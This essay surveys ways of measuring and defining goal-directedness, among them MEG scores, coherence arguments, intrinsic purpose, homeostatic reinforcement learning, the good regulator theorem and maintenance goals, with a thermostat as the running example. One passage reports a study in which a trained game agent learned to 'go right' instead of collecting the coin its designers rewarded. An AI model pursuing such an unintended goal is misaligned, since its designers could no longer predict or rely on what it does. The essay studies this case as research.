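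A system that consistently fails at a goal scores as high as one that consistently succeeds. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of getting it, and a thermostat wired backwards would score the same for the goal of keeping a room comfortable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance, which seems a sensible correction for anyone who wants to know what a system is for.

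They tested the score on a grid where the agent has to get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies can reach a large goal by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. When they had the algorithm search for the goal that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better than the official one.

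They also prove a result that applies to the thermostat. If the furnace affects the householder's comfort only through the room's temperature, the thermostat's score for controlling the temperature is at least as high as its score for controlling comfort. So MEG can't show that a system pursues a distant outcome for its own sake if the system affects that outcome only through a nearer one.

### A working thermostat and a stuck switch

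MacDermott and colleagues' formula is easy to apply to a thermostat. Their paper doesn't include this example, so the figures here are a new calculation. Suppose a room is either cold or warm, and the thermostat can switch the furnace on or off. Utility is +1 for the right action ("on" in a cold room, "off" in a warm one) and −1 for the wrong one.

A working thermostat always takes the right action. The best model predicts it perfectly, so it scores 0.69 however often the room is cold.

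Now suppose that the switch is stuck on "off". It takes the right action whenever the room is warm and the wrong one whenever the room is cold. If the room is cold for a fraction c of the time, the best model makes mistakes at the same rate, and the score is

`MEG = log 2 + c × log c + (1 − c) × log(1 − c)`

| How often the room is cold | Working thermostat | Switch stuck on "off" |
|---|---|---|
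| 50% of the time | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 1% of the time | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| never | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A regulator that has not been disturbed looks almost the same as an object that does nothing. In a room that is cold 1% of the time, the stuck switch scores almost as high as the thermostat. It does the right thing 99% of the time, so somebody who assumed it was trying to keep the room comfortable but sometimes failed would predict its behaviour very well. If the room is never cold, the two machines behave identically, and no score based on their behaviour could separate them.

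MEG is working as intended here, since it measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour in the circumstances the system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues say this themselves, and warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different circumstances. The stuck switch shows that two very different policies can also get nearly the same score. Choosing the circumstances addresses both problems. If an experimenter chills the room half the time, the stuck switch's score falls to 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest scoring systems under deliberate changes of this kind, much as the causal test in *Discovering Agents* does, but leave it to future work.

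The score also depends on which actions the observer thinks are available. The stuck switch scores 0.64 because the calculation counts "on" as an available action, though it is debatable whether a stuck switch has two options or one. A brick has only one option, so n is 1, log n is 0, and its score is always 0.

### Any behaviour maximises something

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, published in 2018, Shah attacks a common argument about advanced AI. According to this argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will make choices that leave it worse off than it needed to be. A very intelligent agent would avoid such choices, so it would look as if it were maximising expected utility, and therefore it would have a goal. Shah accepts that it would look that way but denies that this means anything, because everything looks that way. For any policy, one can define

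`U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise`

The policy maximises this function perfectly, whatever it does. Shah's examples are a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise utility in this sense, but neither seems to have a goal. The theorems behind the argument restrict how an agent should choose between gambles, given its preferences over outcomes. But if an outcome can be an entire history of the world, including the agent's own actions, any behaviour fits some set of preferences.

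*Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a 2021 survey by Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, found little disagreement with this point but several ideas about what to do next. A writer called Ronny proposed asking whether maximising utility is the simplest explanation of what a system does. The utility function tailored to the twitching robot has to list every twitch, so it explains no more than a description of the motor would. Another writer, Hoagy, would count only utility functions for which the system's available actions systematically change its expected utility. Richard Ngo replied that consistency arguments apply to real cases only after people have restricted the preferences to ones they find relevant, and that it is therefore more candid to talk about goals and admit that identifying them involves human judgment.

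Both formal scores have a defence against Shah's construction. Orseau and colleagues can give complicated goals less weight. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's own actions from the outcomes its goal can refer to. They concede that without this restriction, every policy that always responds the same way to the same situation would get the maximum score, and the stuck switch would score 0.69 for the goal of being off. The restriction works, but someone has to decide what counts as an action and what counts as an outcome, and the furnace being on could be either.

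Shah's own proposal, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, is to look at how a system behaves in new circumstances. Two programs might both play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by looking ahead through the possible games and the other by looking up each move in a giant table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The program that looks ahead then still plays perfectly, but the one with the table loses to any competent opponent. Shah concludes that a system has a goal if one can predict what it will do in new situations by asking what would best achieve that goal.

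This is close to the causal test, and the thermostat fails it in the same way, because a thermostat connected to a cooler behaves like the program with the table. But the thermostat would pass if the only new circumstance were a colder night than any before and the furnace were powerful enough. Whether a goal predicts behaviour in new circumstances therefore depends on how new they are. Shah also admits that he doesn't know how to explain in theory why "human well-being" should count as a goal but "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not.

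### Comparing a policy with randomly chosen ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid picking a single goal by drawing many at random. They generate policies in three ways. They pick some policies at random. For others, they give random rewards to all the states of a small world, or to the moves between them, and find a policy that collects nearly as much reward as possible. For the rest, they do the same but reward only a few states or moves, which should favour policies that plan several steps ahead. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that it is likelier to come from the reward-based methods than from random choice:

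`G = P(policy | random rewards) / P(policy | random choice)`

There are far too many reward functions to work this out directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If they show it equal numbers of policies from each method, and it gives a probability P that the reward-based method produced a particular policy, then that policy's G is P/(1 − P). A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4, and 0.5 gives a score of 1.

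The experiment used 10,000 small worlds, each with ten states and four possible moves, including one that stays in the current state. The most useful single feature for the classifier was whether the policy stayed where it was. Policies that stayed put less and could reach more of the other states tended to rate as more goal-directed.

That clue makes sense in a random world, where a policy without a goal may stop anywhere. It is a poor guide to maintenance goals, because a system whose goal is already met should often stay where it is. A classifier that learned this clue might well label a thermostat in a warm room as having no goal. MEG doesn't have this bias, since it compares the thermostat's inaction with the behaviour that would serve the proposed goal.

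Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models to tell whether training had given the models feedback on one word fragment at a time or on all of them. The results suggest that classifiers can detect how a model was trained, but it is a further assumption that sparse feedback makes a model goal-directed.

### Whether such a score can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise both behavioural scores and attempts to find goals inside a system. Some of their objections weaken the case for MEG more than others.

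Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. Wandering at random is then as good a way to get cheese as any other, so it can't be distinguished from seeking cheese. The same happens if a stone replaces the mouse. But MEG gives 0 in both cases, because it gives 0 for any goal that the system can't affect, and they acknowledge that this may resolve the stone case. They object that 0 is then also the highest score available, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed, but that seems harmless if the score is 0.

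The stronger objection behind these examples is that MEG doesn't always distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. If a thermostat's furnace runs out of oil, the switch no longer affects the temperature, so the thermostat's score for controlling the temperature drops to 0. Yet it still closes the switch every time the room cools, as it did before.

They next ask exactly what the mouse wants. It might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or cheese now but not later. Somebody can always add another condition to a goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions. This affects MEG, which gives a score only for the outcomes that somebody thought to include. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the choice of variables matters a great deal and that a low score doesn't prove the absence of a goal. An experimenter can narrow down a thermostat's possible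 goals by putting a candle next to its sensor, but nobody can test every possible condition.

Their last objection to MEG involves two mice after the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, and both are reasoning this way. MEG assumes a single system acting on surroundings that don't reason about it. Game theory can handle the two mice, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This objection also applies to MEG when two machines adapt to each other, but not to every pair of machines. If a heater set to 20 degrees shares a room with an air conditioner set to 18, an observer scoring the heater can treat the air conditioner as part of the room, because its rule is fixed.

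Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Both the linear and the non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, because many different sets of weights can carry out the same task.

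The experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't identify these tasks from raw weights, and sorting points into two groups is a rather thin example of a goal. Other researchers have had more success using a network's activity while it runs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the approximate location of a goal from the activity of a model that was finding its way through a grid. The experiment doesn't affect MEG, which doesn't use information about the system's internals.

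Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because several interpretations of a system may predict it equally well. They are right that a thermostat has no MEG score independent of an evaluator's choices. But once the evaluator has stated the goal, the available actions and the circumstances, whether the score is 0.64 or 0 isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, what starts an activity isn't a matter of opinion once somebody has drawn the system's boundary. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

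They would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations and watch for signs of goal-directedness, such as persistence, without deciding beforehand what the goal is. This would help detect goals that nobody has thought to list. But someone still has to choose what happens in the simulation, including whether the simulated house ever gets cold.

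## Tracing where the goal came from

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the furnace in the same conditions whether a householder turned the dial or a falling book knocked it there, so every test so far gives the same result in both cases. Some philosophers consider this a flaw in the tests. They think that a system has a goal in the full sense only if the goal is its own, and that the thermostat's target belongs to somebody else.

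### The 1950 exchange

Taylor (1950) made an early version of this objection to the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He noted in passing that their definition of behaviour covers a motionless object with other things moving around it. By that definition, a thermostat in a warm room counts as behaving whenever somebody walks past.

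His larger worry was that an observer can't identify the goal of a lifeless thing's behaviour without tacitly relying on human purposes. A running furnace, for instance, warms the room, burns oil, hums and dries the air. People call the warmth its goal because that is the effect they want.

Taylor also imagined a torpedo that a ship pulls in by a cable attached to its nose. The torpedo reaches the ship from wherever it starts, and the cable corrects any drift on the way, so it seems to do what a target-seeking torpedo does. This is a weak example, because the 1943 scheme already classes the towed torpedo as passive, since the ship supplies the energy. Taylor could have fixed this by putting the winch inside the torpedo, but then the torpedo may be seeking the ship after all.

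Taylor also suggested that one could describe negative feedback without mentioning a goal. The 1943 paper describes control by the margin of error relative to a specific goal. Taylor thought this was equivalent to saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. The two descriptions aren't quite equivalent, because friction also opposes whatever a sliding box is doing but doesn't steer it towards a particular stopping place. A thermostat opposes cooling below 18 degrees but not cooling from 25 to 22, and Taylor's description doesn't capture that difference.

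Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, quotes their best example, in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. They thought science had to recognise purpose from what a thing does and should apply the same standard to animals and machines.

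Taylor then proposed that behaviour is purposive if the thing that behaves desires some outcome, believes the behaviour will help bring it about, and behaves that way. Neither the belief nor the desire has to be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also pointed out that in 1917 the philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed a thesis virtually identical to the cyberneticians', with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples.

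The thermostat example supports Rosenblueth and Wiener's view that the goal is not only in the observer's mind. If somebody fits a less efficient burner, the thermostat burns more oil to hold the temperature, rather than letting the room cool to keep its oil use the same. So it is regulating the temperature and not the oil. If somebody puts a candle beside its sensor, it lets the room go cold, which nobody in the house wants. What the thermostat regulates can therefore differ from what people want it to regulate, so its goal can't simply be their purpose.

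Taylor's argument about the makers is stronger. Nothing in the thermostat explains why its dial is at 20 and not at 16. The two cars in the other example also differ in what would make them stop. A driver who discovers that he is chasing the wrong man will probably stop, because he had some further reason for wanting to hit the man. The mechanism will stop only if its builder gave it some way to detect the mistake. Until then both cars behave alike, but calling off the chase would mean talking to the driver in one case and finding the builder in the other.

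### Extrinsic and intrinsic purpose

Philosophers call this the difference between *extrinsic* and *intrinsic* purpose. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because its maker or user gives it one, while an organism seems to have intrinsic purpose because its own activity keeps it growing, surviving and reproducing. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) traces the distinction through Aristotle and Kant and argues that the cyberneticians blurred it, a confusion they inherited from behaviourist psychology. Nahas agrees with mid-century critics of cybernetics that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can attribute it.

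On this view, a thermostat's goal can't be evidence that it is an agent, because one has to know whether it is an agent before crediting it with a goal. Nahas accepts that order and explains the functions of tools by the goals of the agents who use them. For Nahas, something is an agent because it pursues a way of life, in which many goal-directed activities fit together over a whole life cycle. A thermostat has only one activity. Grey Walter's tortoise has several that fit together loosely, such as seeking light and getting round obstacles, but nothing like a life cycle.

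A thermostat's goal comes from at least two people. The manufacturer decided that the device would regulate temperature, and the householder decided on 20 degrees. Their decisions explain the target and help predict when it will change, such as when the householder goes on holiday, but they aren't needed to explain what the furnace does tonight. *The Engineering of Purpose* introduces feedback with a toilet tank, where the set-point depends on where the float sits on the link that joins it to the valve. The tank fills to the same level whether a plumber put the float there or it slipped.

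### Goals that come from training or evolution

When a system learns its policy, its developers choose a reward and some training situations rather than setting a goal directly, and training may produce a goal that nobody chose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. They had rewarded the program for getting the coin, but it had learned something closer to "go right".

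This makes it hard to say that the designers supplied the goal. They caused the program to have it, but they didn't intend it, and anyone predicting the program's behavior from their plans would have been wrong. That doesn't make the goal the program's own in Nahas's sense, because the program doesn't benefit from achieving it.

Biologists have a similar account of where animal goals come from. In 1974, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr declared the problem of purpose in biology solved. On his account, natural selection shapes a genetic program over many generations, and each organism develops according to that program. Mayr used the word *teleonomic* for any process that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program. Nahas objects that this account, like the cybernetic one, leaves open whose goal it is.

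It is hard to dismiss a machine's goals just because they came from outside, since some human drives did too. People didn't choose to feel thirsty. Evolution left them with the drive, much as training leaves a program with its tendencies. If an outside origin were enough to make a goal borrowed, thirst would be borrowed too, so anyone who thinks thirst belongs to the person who has it needs some other test of ownership.

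### What the system needs to go on existing

The most popular alternative is that a goal is a system's own if the system's existence depends on achieving it. Hans Jonas, who criticised cybernetics in the 1950s and again in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), argued that a target-seeking torpedo carries out a purpose without having one, because it has no needs and loses nothing if it misses the ship. In his view, living things have needs because they must keep taking in and replacing matter to remain what they are, and they perceive and move to meet those needs.

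Ezequiel Di Paolo argues in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that accounts of this kind are incomplete. *Autopoiesis* is the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for a cell's continual production of its own parts. A cell either keeps this up or dies, but one that is slowly running out of sugar is as alive as a well-fed one, so autopoiesis alone can't explain why its situation is worse. Di Paolo adds *adaptivity*, the ability to tell whether a course leads towards or away from the limits of survival, and to turn back before reaching them.

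The thermostat does something similar when it turns the furnace on at 18 degrees, but 18 degrees wouldn't damage it. Suppose a manufacturer fits it with electronics that fail permanently below 10 degrees. Now the thermostat needs a warm room to keep working, and it turns the furnace on in time to prevent its own failure. It still seems odd to say that the new electronics have given it a goal of its own. Di Paolo and Jonas can explain this, because the thermostat doesn't produce any of its own parts. But then their accounts depend mostly on self-production, and being at risk isn't enough to give a system its own goal.

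Daniel Nicholson made much the same distinction in 2013. *A Matter of Time* reports his argument that a user or designer assigns the function of a hammer, thermostat or engine, whereas the products of an organism's processes help maintain the system in which those processes occur. An enzyme, for example, has a function because of what it contributes to the cell that makes it.

*A Matter of Time* treats accounts based on stability alone as too permissive. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all persist or return to a previous state, but the norms that govern them have different origins. The paper separates four properties that other writers often run together:

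- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates the structures that make its own processes possible.
- *Goal-directedness*: it maintains or reaches an organisation that supports its survival, for instance by compensating for disturbances.
- *Agency*: it also has an anticipatory organisation of its own, which changes how it interacts with its surroundings in the light of possible futures.
- *Open-endedness*: it can change what it measures, what it can do and what counts as success.

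A cell that only repaired damage after it happened could be goal-directed in this sense without being an agent. A thermostat would not be goal-directed, since a room at 20 degrees does nothing to support the thermostat's organisation. This sense of "goal-directed" is much narrower than the one used in any of the tests so far. The paper orders the four properties only in part, allows for exceptions, and warns that having an internal purpose can't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

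The warning is sensible, because self-maintenance is a fact about how a system works now, not about its history. Nobody has yet built a fully autonomous cell from scratch. If a chemist planned every molecule of one, and it repaired itself and swam towards food like any other cell, its goals would still be its own on this account. A goal belongs to a system because of what it does for that system, although the account's defenders often describe it as tracing where the goal came from.

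In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran, who helped write the three conditions for agency discussed earlier, argues that self-maintaining systems bring a different kind of causation, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. His example is a whispered word, which may carry about 10⁻⁹ joules of sound energy yet can send millions of people to another country, while moving the same bodies by force would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. Such a gap isn't special to living things, since a thermostat's small switch also controls a large flow of heat. The whisper can have this effect because the people already have stored energy and a policy for using it, and a furnace with a full oil tank has both.

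Goals that work against survival are a harder problem. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. If a goal is an organism's own only when it helps to keep that organism alive, spawning isn't the salmon's own goal. Spawning does help to maintain the salmon's lineage, but the individual fish is what pursues the goal. Nahas's idea of a way of life handles this case better, since spawning is part of the salmon's life cycle. However, it replaces a simple physical test with a judgment about which activities belong to a way of life.

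### Steering from outside

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, give almost the opposite account of where goals come from. They hold that goal-directedness always involves a small thing moving inside a larger structure, which they call a *field*, that directs it. Their main example is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal it. It climbs over stones, pushes through grass and crosses an experimenter's hand without losing its course. The pattern of polarised light in the sky keeps it straight. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

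The beetle needs eyes, nerves and legs, but Babcock and McShea argue that none of these contains information about which way to go. If the beetle relied on a map or a fixed series of steps stored in its brain, a single knock could send it in the wrong direction with nothing to correct it. Light from the sky, however, is available wherever the beetle ends up. They say the same of cells in an embryo. When a cell strays, chemical gradients much larger than the cell guide it back into place.

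For Babcock and McShea, agency depends on whether the field that directs a system is inside the system. A swimmer in a rip current moves away from the beach because the current carries her. Another swimmer moves away because children are being noisy near the shore and she wants quiet. Both are goal-directed, but only the second acts as an agent, because her wanting quiet is a brain state that directs smaller parts of her nervous system, which direct her muscles. The field and the things it directs are all parts of her. Agency also comes in degrees, depending on how many such layers the system contains. A rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed but has almost no agency, and a bacterium swimming up a food gradient has a little agency.

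This account suits reactive systems well because it treats goal-directed things as guided from outside. In the heated house, the air is the field, and the thermostat responds to it much as a beetle responds to the sky. But the air only determines how warm the sensor is, and the furnace comes on at 18 degrees because of how the dial is set. Similarly, the same sky could guide a beetle towards the pile if its nervous system used the light differently, so something in the beetle must determine where it goes when it steers by the light.

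Babcock and McShea partly concede this when they say that a field alone doesn't determine whether something that enters it will behave in a goal-directed way. Their account is therefore better at explaining how a system stays on course than why it has that course. But it identifies a dependence on the system's surroundings that the other accounts neglect. A beetle with its eyes covered or a thermostat with a candle beside it goes wrong even though nothing inside it has broken.

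### Whether the origin matters if the behaviour is the same

If two systems would do the same things in every possible situation, knowing where their goals came from can't improve predictions of what they will do on their own. The origin matters in practice mainly because the source of a goal can often still change it, as when a householder resets a thermostat, though evolution can't change thirst in a living person.

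| System | Where the target came from | What can change it now | What the system loses by missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | a manufacturer and a householder | anyone who turns the dial | nothing |
| Homeostat | Ashby, who chose the limits | somebody who rebuilds its relays | nothing |
| Program with a frozen policy | training on a reward that developers chose | more training | nothing |
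| Human body temperature | evolution | a fever or some drugs | possibly its life |

Origin can also matter for blame and for what people owe to a system. If a mechanical car runs somebody down, a court will want to know who built it. If a system can be better or worse off, there may be reasons to care whether it gets what it needs, though no such reasons apply to Jonas's torpedo. These are good reasons to ask whose goal a system is pursuing, but the answer doesn't change the prediction that the torpedo will hit the ship.

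### An agent with needs that a designer chose

Some learning systems have built-in needs, which makes it harder to say whether their goals are their own. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability* (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that an animal's reward is the amount by which an outcome brings its body closer to its set-points. The proposal was meant to explain why food is much more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one.

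Suppose that an agent has two needs, food and water, with a set-point of 10 for each, and that its present state is (6, 9). With straight-line distance, its drive D and its reward are

`D = √((10 − food)² + (10 − water)²)`

`reward = D before − D after`

At (6, 9) the drive is √17, or 4.12. The agent's options then compare as follows.

| Action | New state | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
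| Eat 2 units | (8, 9) | 2.24 | +1.89 |
| Eat 4 units | (10, 9) | 1.00 | +3.12 |
| Eat 10 units | (16, 9) | 6.08 | −1.96 |
| Drink 1 unit | (6, 10) | 4.00 | +0.12 |

Overeating gives the agent a reward of −1.96 because the agent finishes further from its set-points than it began. The drink earns this hungry agent only 0.12, but would earn it 1.00 if its food were already at 10. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in animals, in which one strong need reduces the value of satisfying another.

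The agent also avoids some gambles. A guaranteed meal of 2 units earns 1.89, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing earns 1.56 on average, even though both offer the same expected amount of food. The last 2 units are worth less than the first 2 because by then the missing unit of water makes up more of the remaining distance.

One might expect a clever agent to starve itself so that it could enjoy a larger meal later. The arithmetic prevents this. Whatever a meal earns by reducing the drive, the fast that came before it has already cost. Keramati and Gutkin prove a more general result for agents that value later rewards less. If each step multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number just below 1, the total is

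`Σ γᵗ × rewardₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × Dₜ₊₁`

where D₀ is the drive at the start and both sums run over all later steps. The agent can't change D₀, so it collects the most reward by keeping the later drives as small as possible. Seeking reward and staying near the set-points are then the same task.

An agent at its set-points gains nothing by eating, and if its body never changed it could stay still forever, like a thermostat in a warm room. But its body uses up food and water. If each falls by half a unit an hour, an agent that starts at (10, 10) is at (8, 8) four hours later, with a drive of 2.83. It now has a reason to find both, even though nothing in its surroundings has changed. As long as the boundary encloses the agent's body as well as its controller, the agent acts without any outside disturbance.

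The system's goal is internally motivated in the sense that the system can start action itself, but not in the sense that the goal originated there, because a designer set both set-points to 10. Changing the set-point for food from 10 to 16 would change the reward for the same meal from -1.96 to 9.05. Keramati and Gutkin were modelling animals, whose set-points came from evolution, but their equations work equally well whoever supplies the set-points.

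Later researchers have built agents of this kind with large neural networks. In *Emergence of Integrated Behaviors Through Direct Optimization for Homeostasis*, Naoto Yoshida and colleagues (2024) trained simulated agents in two environments, compared several ways of defining the reward, and found that rewarding a fall in drive worked best. The trained agents adjusted their behaviour to the state of their simulated bodies, and the approach still worked when agents had to navigate by sight. In a 2025 review, Yoshida, Henning Sprekeler and Gutkin argue that the same principle can produce exploration and risk avoidance without a separate reward for either. So a designer can specify a few set-points and get a fairly wide range of behaviour without listing it in advance.

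This is better evidence that the agents pursue goals than that the goals are their own. A simulated agent "dies" when one of its variables leaves a permitted range, but only because a line in the program ends the run. The network's weights survive, and the next run can start with them. Some researchers have proposed giving AI systems needs of their own to make them safer. A robot with a real battery would come closer to having such a need, since a low charge would stop it from working. But unlike the bacterium, the robot doesn't make its own parts, such as its battery and motors, and somebody can recharge it a week after it stops.

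## Checking whether the system acts before it is disturbed

A thermostat set to 20 degrees starts the furnace only after the room has cooled to 18. A person who hears that a frost is coming can light a fire while the room is still warm, preventing the drop in temperature that the thermostat can only correct. Most of the tests so far disturb a system and record what it does next, so they can miss this difference.

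A regulator can also prevent an error without acting before the disturbance. A heating system with a sensor on an outside wall can raise its output as soon as frost arrives, before the cold reaches the rooms. A regulator may therefore respond to an error, to the disturbance that would cause the error, or to a forecast of that disturbance.

### Why a regulator that waits for errors can't be perfect

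Ashby, who built the homeostat, argued in the 1950s that a regulator driven by error can never hold the variable it controls perfectly steady. One of his examples was a water bath with a thermostat. The bath can't detect someone bringing a cold flask to put in it, so its heater comes on only once the water has begun to cool.

A heater that responds only to the room's present temperature can't keep the room at exactly 20 degrees on both a mild day and a freezing one. The room needs more heat on the freezing day to stay at 20 degrees, but the heater would give out the same heat on both days because it would get the same reading.

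If a heater supplies 2 kilowatts for each degree the room is below 20, a room that loses 4 kilowatts will settle at 18 degrees. Doubling the heater's response to 4 kilowatts per degree brings the room to 19, and no finite response brings it to 20. Engineers can remove this lasting error with a controller that keeps raising the heater's output as long as the room is too cold, then holds that output. The room then returns to 20, but the controller reached the right output only because the room had been too cold for a while.

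The error can be very small, though. A sensitive controller might respond to a drop of a tenth of a degree and so prevent a drop of ten degrees.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. Regulation by error can't bring the entropy to zero, but a regulator that gets its information directly from the cause of the disturbance can in principle. For example, when a cow is in a stream of ice-cold air, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body makes more heat before the blood cools. The cow also has a reflex that responds to a fall in blood temperature, but this is normally only a reserve.

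The reserve is useful because a regulator can respond directly only to causes it can sense. A heating system's outdoor sensor can't detect an open window upstairs. If the installer misjudged how fast the house loses heat, the system will keep supplying the wrong amount of heat unless something also measures the room's temperature.

The cow still waits for cold air to reach its skin, but it acts before anything has gone wrong. Acting only when disturbed is therefore different from acting only after something has gone wrong. A thermostat does both, because the only disturbance it can detect is a change in the temperature it regulates.

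### Allostasis

Bodies also adjust before a disturbance arrives. A runner's heart speeds up before the race starts, and the taste of food can make the body release insulin before sugar from the meal reaches the blood. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word *allostasis*, meaning stability through change, for regulation in which the brain predicts what the body will need and prepares for it. On this view, the target for a variable such as blood pressure changes with the expected demand, so a pressure that is too high for sleep may be right for somebody about to run.

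This makes it harder to identify a goal by looking for a fixed set-point. The runner's pulse rises to prepare for the race, but an observer who assumed that the heart maintains one resting rate would record the rise as a failure of regulation.

Some physiologists see no need for a new word because they already count such preparation as part of homeostasis. That dispute is mostly about terms. For the question of goals, it matters more whether the system adjusts before the need arises or after. The 1943 classification drew a similar distinction between a cat that runs to where the mouse will be and an amoeba that follows its source.

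### What the good regulator theorem proves

Forecasting seems to require some kind of model, and people often cite Conant and Ashby's theorem as proof that every good regulator has one. The theorem proves something narrower. Let S be the state of the system that needs regulating, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome. A fixed rule ψ gives the outcome for each combination of state and action:

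`Z = ψ(R, S)`

`H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log p(z)`

A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy H(Z) as low as possible. The theorem says that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so that

`R = h(S)`

for some function h. To prove it, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to one state with either of two actions, and that these lead to different outcomes. Using one action a little more often and the other a little less can make the two outcomes more unequal in probability, which always lowers the entropy. For example, two outcomes with probabilities of 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. But the entropy was supposed to be as low as possible already. So all the actions that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing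 any worse.

Conant and Ashby call the result a model because the regulator's actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping h". A thermostat has a model in this weak sense, because "on when cold, off when warm" is such a mapping. A mapping that gives the same action in every state also qualifies. If closing one vent kept a cellar at 12 degrees in all weather, the simplest optimal regulator would just keep the vent closed, and its "model" would contain no information about the weather. The entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome is held steady, so a heater that held a living room at exactly 5 degrees would be optimal too.

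Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators aren't models, but say these are all unnecessarily complex, so the "every" in their title is too strong. Their proof also doesn't require the regulator to represent anything about the future.

Later researchers have tried to prove something closer to the title. In 2021 John Wentworth changed the set-up so that the regulator has incomplete information about the system and must decide what to remember before it learns which task it will face. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that still allows the best choices must record the probability of each state of the system, given what the regulator has observed. This is much more like a model, which a thermostat doesn't need because it only ever has one task.

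In 2025 Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. The beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's interpretation, like the belief about the room that Dennett attributes to a thermostat. So good regulation alone is weak evidence that a system forecasts anything.

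### Reactive and proactive maintenance goals

Programmers have made the difference between correcting and preventing errors exact. They work with belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that keep explicit records of their beliefs, goals and plans. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006), in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*, distinguished two kinds of maintenance goal, which they developed further in *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (2014). For a condition m that the agent should keep true, the two kinds have different triggers:

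`reactive: the agent believes that m is false`

`proactive: the agent believes that m is true but predicts that it will become false`

Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, describe the life cycle of such a goal, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent takes on the goal, which stays inactive until the agent activates it.
2. The agent monitors the condition. If it has a way of looking ahead, it also checks whether the condition will stay true.
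3. If the condition fails, the agent adopts a *recovery goal* of making it true again. If the agent only predicts a failure, it adopts a *preventive goal* of avoiding it.
4. The agent carries out a plan for that new goal, and tries again if the plan fails.
5. Once the condition is true again, or the agent no longer predicts a failure, it goes back to monitoring.

The cycle can repeat indefinitely. It ends when the agent drops the goal, the goal is no longer relevant, or a failure condition set by the designer becomes true. The designer also supplies the method of looking ahead. Harland and colleagues expect this method to be not fully reliable and to look only a limited time ahead.

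A thermostat in a warm room is much like an agent at step 2. The agent has the goal even if it only monitors for a month, because the goal is an item in its records. This shows that engineers can define "having a goal" precisely without requiring the system to be acting on it. It doesn't prove that the thermostat has a goal, since the thermostat keeps no such records.

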